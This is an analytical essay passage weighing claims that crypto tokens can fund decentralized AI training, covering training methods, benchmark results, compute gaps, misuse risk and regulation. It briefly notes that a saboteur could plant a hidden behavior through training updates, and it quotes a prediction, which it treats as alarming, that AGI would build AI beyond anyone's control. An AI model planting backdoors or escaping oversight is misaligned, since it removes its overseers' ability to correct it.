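Lehman believes in decentralized AI and invests in it, but told Shaughnessy "I still wonder" about the need for speculative tokens. Lehman could more easily imagine success for companies that spread their work across many sites without fully decentralizing it, and that pay contributors in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price. Contributors would then earn a wage instead of a stake in the model.

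In the same conversation, Shaughnessy praised Nous, Gensyn, Prime Intellect and Exo for attracting so much interest "without tokens". This counts against the claim that tokens will fund open AI. Lehman replied that these teams were solving problems that matter to all of AI, and that they would need blockchains later to coordinate strangers and perhaps to reward them.

A better argument for tokens is that they let a new network with no revenue pay thousands of contributors with a claim on future income, much as startups pay employees partly in shares. The network could raise money from venture capitalists instead, but they would want to own the model in return.

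Tokens are less useful for finding customers. Shaughnessy asks whether crypto projects can "effectively bootstrap the demand side" and leaves the question open. A token that includes a right to use the model might attract some developers, as Long's credentials are meant to do. But developers have little reason to want the credential unless the model is good or cheap, in which case an ordinary subscription would probably sell too. Catalini doubts that decentralized AI will win by offering the same kind of product as the labs, and points out that the free operating system Linux never dominated desktop computers but later succeeded in the cloud.

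People who only want access can already get it from free open-weight models, without any crypto. Long responds that these models depend on the goodwill of large companies, which can stop releasing them at any time. In 2024, Long predicted that companies would not keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Moonshot was still doing so in 2026 with Kimi K3, so the prediction has not come true yet, but users of these models do depend on companies continuing to release them.

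People who want to reduce that dependence have options besides a token. The AI Alliance is organizing a shared training project whose partners contribute data. The Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* promises them access to the improved models, the right to make their own versions and a say in governance, all of which a membership agreement can provide. Tokens have a clearer advantage when a network wants to divide revenue among thousands of strangers, but this form of ownership also gives the network the strongest reason to keep the weights closed.

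## Whether decentralized networks can compete, and whether they are safe

A share in a model is worth little if nobody wants to use the model, so Shaughnessy's case depends on decentralized networks being able to produce good models. If they can, those models might be dangerous, because they would be powerful and nobody would control them.

### Shaughnessy's changing confidence

In early 2024 Shaughnessy seemed to expect crypto networks to "simply win", and the Delphi Digital essay calls training models on hardware such as people's Macs "an obvious use case". In the thread of 31 October 2024, Shaughnessy pointed more specifically to new training methods and AI agents as reasons for optimism.

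By his 2025 interview with Lehman on The Delphi Podcast, Shaughnessy was more careful. He recalled that people had considered decentralized training "cooked" a year earlier, and thought that recent work by Prime Intellect, Gensyn and Nous had changed the mood. He was still "definitely bullish" because he thought letting everyone use, improve and own AI "logically should lead to a better outcome", but he said the big labs had "clearly better tech right now".

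Both statements can be true if the benefits of openness take time to appear. But the training runs of the past two years are better evidence than logic for judging whether those benefits exist.

### Why training over the internet is hard

During training, many chips each work through a batch of text, calculate small changes to the model's weights, and combine their changes before starting the next batch. In a data center they do this several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow to combine changes that often.

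Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), on machines with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Combining the changes from a single batch would take about eight days. Training needs roughly 235,000 batches, so the whole run would take 5,000 years.

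DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the waiting by making the machines communicate less often. Each machine trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The machines then average their changes and continue from the same updated model. The DeepMind researchers found only a small loss of quality. In the example, communicating 500 times less often would still leave about ten years of waiting, so developers also compress what the machines send.

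*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the startup Covenant AI did this for a model with 72 billion parameters. Its software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers. From each block, a machine sends only the 64 largest numbers and saves the rest to add to its next update. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, or about 146 times fewer. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds communicating.

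These savings make training less efficient because the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the problem gets worse with more machines. Epoch AI estimates that going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing power as a data center to get the same result.

Volunteers' machines also vary in speed and can disappear without warning. Pluralis sends more work to the faster machines and routes around any that drop out. During its 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet Avraham and colleagues report that the run reached 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary data center.

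Strangers might also cheat, for example by copying someone else's work to collect the reward. Covenant AI assigns each participant particular texts to train on, and a validator tests whether the participant's changes make the model better at predicting text. If the changes help more with random texts than with the assigned ones, the participant probably didn't do the work and gets a negative score. This seems a good defense against laziness, but it would be less useful against a saboteur whose changes improve the model's predictions and also plant a hidden behavior.

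### What the networks have trained

The table shows four runs in which a network pretrained a model over the internet. Developers measure training text in "word pieces", which are words or parts of words.

| Model | Organizer | Parameters | Word pieces | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, up to 14 sites at once |
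| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 outside machines, admitted by Pluralis |

Nous trained its Consilience model on its Psyche network. The figure in the table is for an early version, since Nous planned to use about 20 trillion tokens (word pieces), according to Galaxy Research, part of a crypto investment firm. When training became unstable, the Nous team went back to an earlier copy of the model. This was sensible, but it shows that one organization could still overrule the network.

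Lidin and colleagues compared three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The early version of Consilience scored 24%, about what guessing would get. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Covenant-72B 67%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%.

Covenant-72B is therefore real progress, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (2026), that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark works for a competitor, but the test scores support his view.

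Participants in the Covenant-72B run needed eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which cost about $1,200 a day according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, though in principle anyone could join. Macrocosmos, which has a rival system, concludes that "almost no one can join". Covenant AI also used at most 20 participants' work in each round, and had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer people took part than it needed. The run was far from the idea of training on people's Macs. Pluralis came closer by using mostly consumer GPUs, but its model was much smaller.

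Macrocosmos' own model, Orion-100B, has 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls its training the largest decentralized run ever publicly announced. That is true of the number of parameters, but a very large model can still have had little training. Macrocosmos used 48 older GPUs in five US data centers, whereas Covenant-72B had up to about 160 newer ones contributing at a time. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described Bittensor's plans for a model ten times the size of Orion-100B.

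### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may suit decentralized networks better than pretraining. In most of the work, a model attempts problems, which separate machines can run without constantly exchanging data. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B in this way. However, a centralized company, China's Alibaba, had already pretrained that model.

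Lehman sees a bigger opportunity here. He told Shaughnessy that a closed lab is like a brilliant child alone in a room with the best tutors, whereas an open network is like a school where the smartest people learn from each other. Outsiders could design training problems for fields that one company might neglect, such as medicine or creative writing. Shaughnessy liked the idea but had trouble seeing how hundreds of millions of people would contribute. Lehman also acknowledged that OpenAI gets a huge amount of valuable data from its users' ordinary use of its products.

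Prime Intellect has since moved some of its work back to a centralized setup, where it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning project. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes how the company's coding agent rewrote itself using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Prime Intellect helped pioneer decentralized training but doesn't always find it the best tool, though this doesn't mean the company has given up on it.

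### The gap to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Covenant-72B, which came out a few months later, did little to change this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per word piece, which gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ calculations, for Covenant-72B. That is within the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ that Epoch AI had estimated for the earlier runs.

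Decentralized training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can keep growing this fast, because they would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth around $30 billion, enough to buy the AI hardware for a frontier model. Based on these examples, Epoch AI thinks the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

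The Bitcoin comparison is probably too favorable to decentralized AI. Bitcoin shows that a token can attract $30 billion of equipment, but its miners don't have to make a product that customers prefer to ChatGPT.

Shaughnessy's colleague, an analyst who writes as Pondering Durian, had reached a similar conclusion in Delphi Digital's 2024 report *Seizing the Means of Production*. The analyst concedes that, with current methods, "co-located superclusters" will keep producing the frontier models because decentralized networks have slow connections, mismatched hardware and unreliable machines. But the analyst still thinks decentralized training is worth pursuing as "a long shot" with a tremendous payoff, partly because not all useful models have to be enormous.

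Better methods won't necessarily narrow the gap either, because the labs can use them too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, using 10 gigawatts of power. One company could own them all, so the distributed AI that Lehman considers "inevitable" may not reduce the labs' power.

The fifth premise requires only that networks offer a real alternative, not that they match the frontier. A model a year or two behind could be good enough for many people, but it would also have to compete with free open-weight models like Kimi K3, which are much stronger than anything a crypto network has trained.

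Donations can also pay for open training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that involves no crypto token and uses computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang. The organizers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each word piece, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion word pieces. By the same rule of thumb, the run would use about five times the computing power of Covenant-72B.

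Moonshot can stop publishing its weights, and decentralized training is most convincing as insurance against that. Keeping that insurance means keeping the networks running while better models are available for free, which is hard to ask of investors who expect a return.

### What Delphi's move into AI shows

Delphi has been expanding from crypto into AI more generally. On Limitless in July 2025, Macedo said the firm had an edge in crypto AI but none yet in the rest of the industry, where it was "paying tuition". The firm was backing young AI fund managers to learn from them, and hoped to speed up its investing in 12 to 24 months.

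Delphi's expansion isn't necessarily a retreat from decentralized AI, because an investor who expects AI to transform everything would want to own ordinary AI companies whether or not crypto networks succeed. Shaughnessy's 2024 list of holdings already included a general AI venture fund and Stability AI, a conventional company that published open models. The expansion does suggest that Delphi doesn't expect crypto networks to capture all the value in AI. It is little evidence of whether they can become a useful counterweight, since a counterweight doesn't have to be the best investment.

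### Ethical caution and dystopia

Shaughnessy counts the labs' ethical caution as a handicap, but the 2024 essay also calls a dystopian AI future "a realistic end-game". If that is right, some hesitation before releasing a powerful model seems wise, whoever built it.

Shaughnessy would presumably reply that the dystopia comes from a few companies controlling AI. That is a danger, but so is an AI that nobody can control. In the essay, Shaughnessy predicts that AGI will use crypto because it won't have a bank account, and that it will build more decentralized AI "outside the control of the Fed or an OpenAI board", and presents this as a point in crypto's favor. Someone who worries about losing control of AI would find it alarming, because nobody can easily freeze an AI's crypto the way a bank can freeze an account.

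### McCormick's grid

Shaughnessy discussed these risks at length with McCormick on The Delphi Podcast in October 2025, and said at the start that McCormick had already changed Shaughnessy's mind on "a bunch of things".

McCormick described a retreat for about 20 leaders in AI and AI security. The organizers drew a grid on the floor, with one axis for slowing AI down or speeding it up and the other for centralizing or decentralizing it. They asked everyone to stand where they thought the world should be. McCormick finds the question hard, and his position on the grid changes. Going slower would give society more time to prepare, but could let a dictatorship reach superintelligence first. A single owner of superintelligence could impose permanent surveillance, while an almost free model that will do anything for anyone could lead to "pretty chaotic worlds".

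Shaughnessy thought the slower half of the grid was "just out of the question". McCormick more or less agreed, because the labs are racing, there is a lot of money to be made, and governments will soon see AI as a decisive military technology.

McCormick noted that decentralization can mean open weights, but it can also mean a balance among several rival developers, which he favors. Such a balance would prevent any one company from dominating, so someone whose main fear is a single ruler of AI doesn't need open weights or crypto. It would not satisfy all of Shaughnessy's complaints, since each developer could still refuse users or change its model without notice.

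Shaughnessy's remarks in the conversation don't fully match either camp's position. Shaughnessy worried that too much restriction leaves people with "nothing", and that rules against harmful uses could stop well-meaning people from building hugely beneficial companies. But Shaughnessy asked McCormick where to draw the line and didn't argue against having one. Shaughnessy was also uneasy about the race with China and wondered whether the two countries might switch places, with the US opening up and the Chinese government taking control of its models once they became good enough.

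### Misuse of open-weight models

McCormick's main example of misuse was an amateur using AI to create a pandemic virus. Shaughnessy asked whether an angry junior researcher could simply ask Claude for a bioweapon. McCormick said it was "definitely not that easy", because labs such as Anthropic train their models to refuse and watch for suspicious users. McCormick was less sure that developers of open models take the same care.

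McCormick proposes many layers of defense against misuse, some of which hold up better than others once a model's weights are released. If a developer leaves data about viruses out of the training text, the model never learns it, and a user would have to supply the missing knowledge. Training a model to refuse is weaker protection, because users with the weights can undo it. Monitoring doesn't work once people run the model at home. Stockpiles of masks and faster vaccine development help no matter where the attacker got the information.

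The best argument for openness is that restricting one more model achieves little when similar ones are already available. Kimi K3's weights are public, so a criminal has no reason to wait for a weaker model from Bittensor. Open weights also let independent researchers look for dangerous abilities and develop defenses. As long as open models trail the closed ones, the labs will usually discover a new danger first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

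As evidence of danger, McCormick cited reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models could make it easier for an amateur to create a dangerous virus. These warnings concern closed models and don't show that open ones have caused harm. They are still relevant because open models tend to gain similar abilities later, and nobody can withdraw an open model's weights if the warnings turn out to be right.

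This makes the fifth premise awkward for Shaughnessy. Decentralized networks add little danger while they are far behind, but they also put little pressure on the labs. If they catch up, they become a counterweight to the labs, but there is no more time to prepare.

### Governing a decentralized training run

Decentralized training could also make AI harder to regulate. Huge data centers are easy to find and belong to a few companies, which is why *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes them as an attractive means of control for governments. A government can order the owner of a data center to stop a dangerous training run, but a run spread over thousands of independent participants has no single owner to receive that order. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind training in data centers.

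For now, a determined government could probably disrupt any of these networks. Covenant-72B's participants needed expensive data center hardware and exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American company. Pluralis decides which machines may join its runs, and Macrocosmos used data centers in the US. This vulnerability should reassure people who worry about unstoppable AI, but it also means that the networks don't yet offer the censorship resistance Shaughnessy wants.
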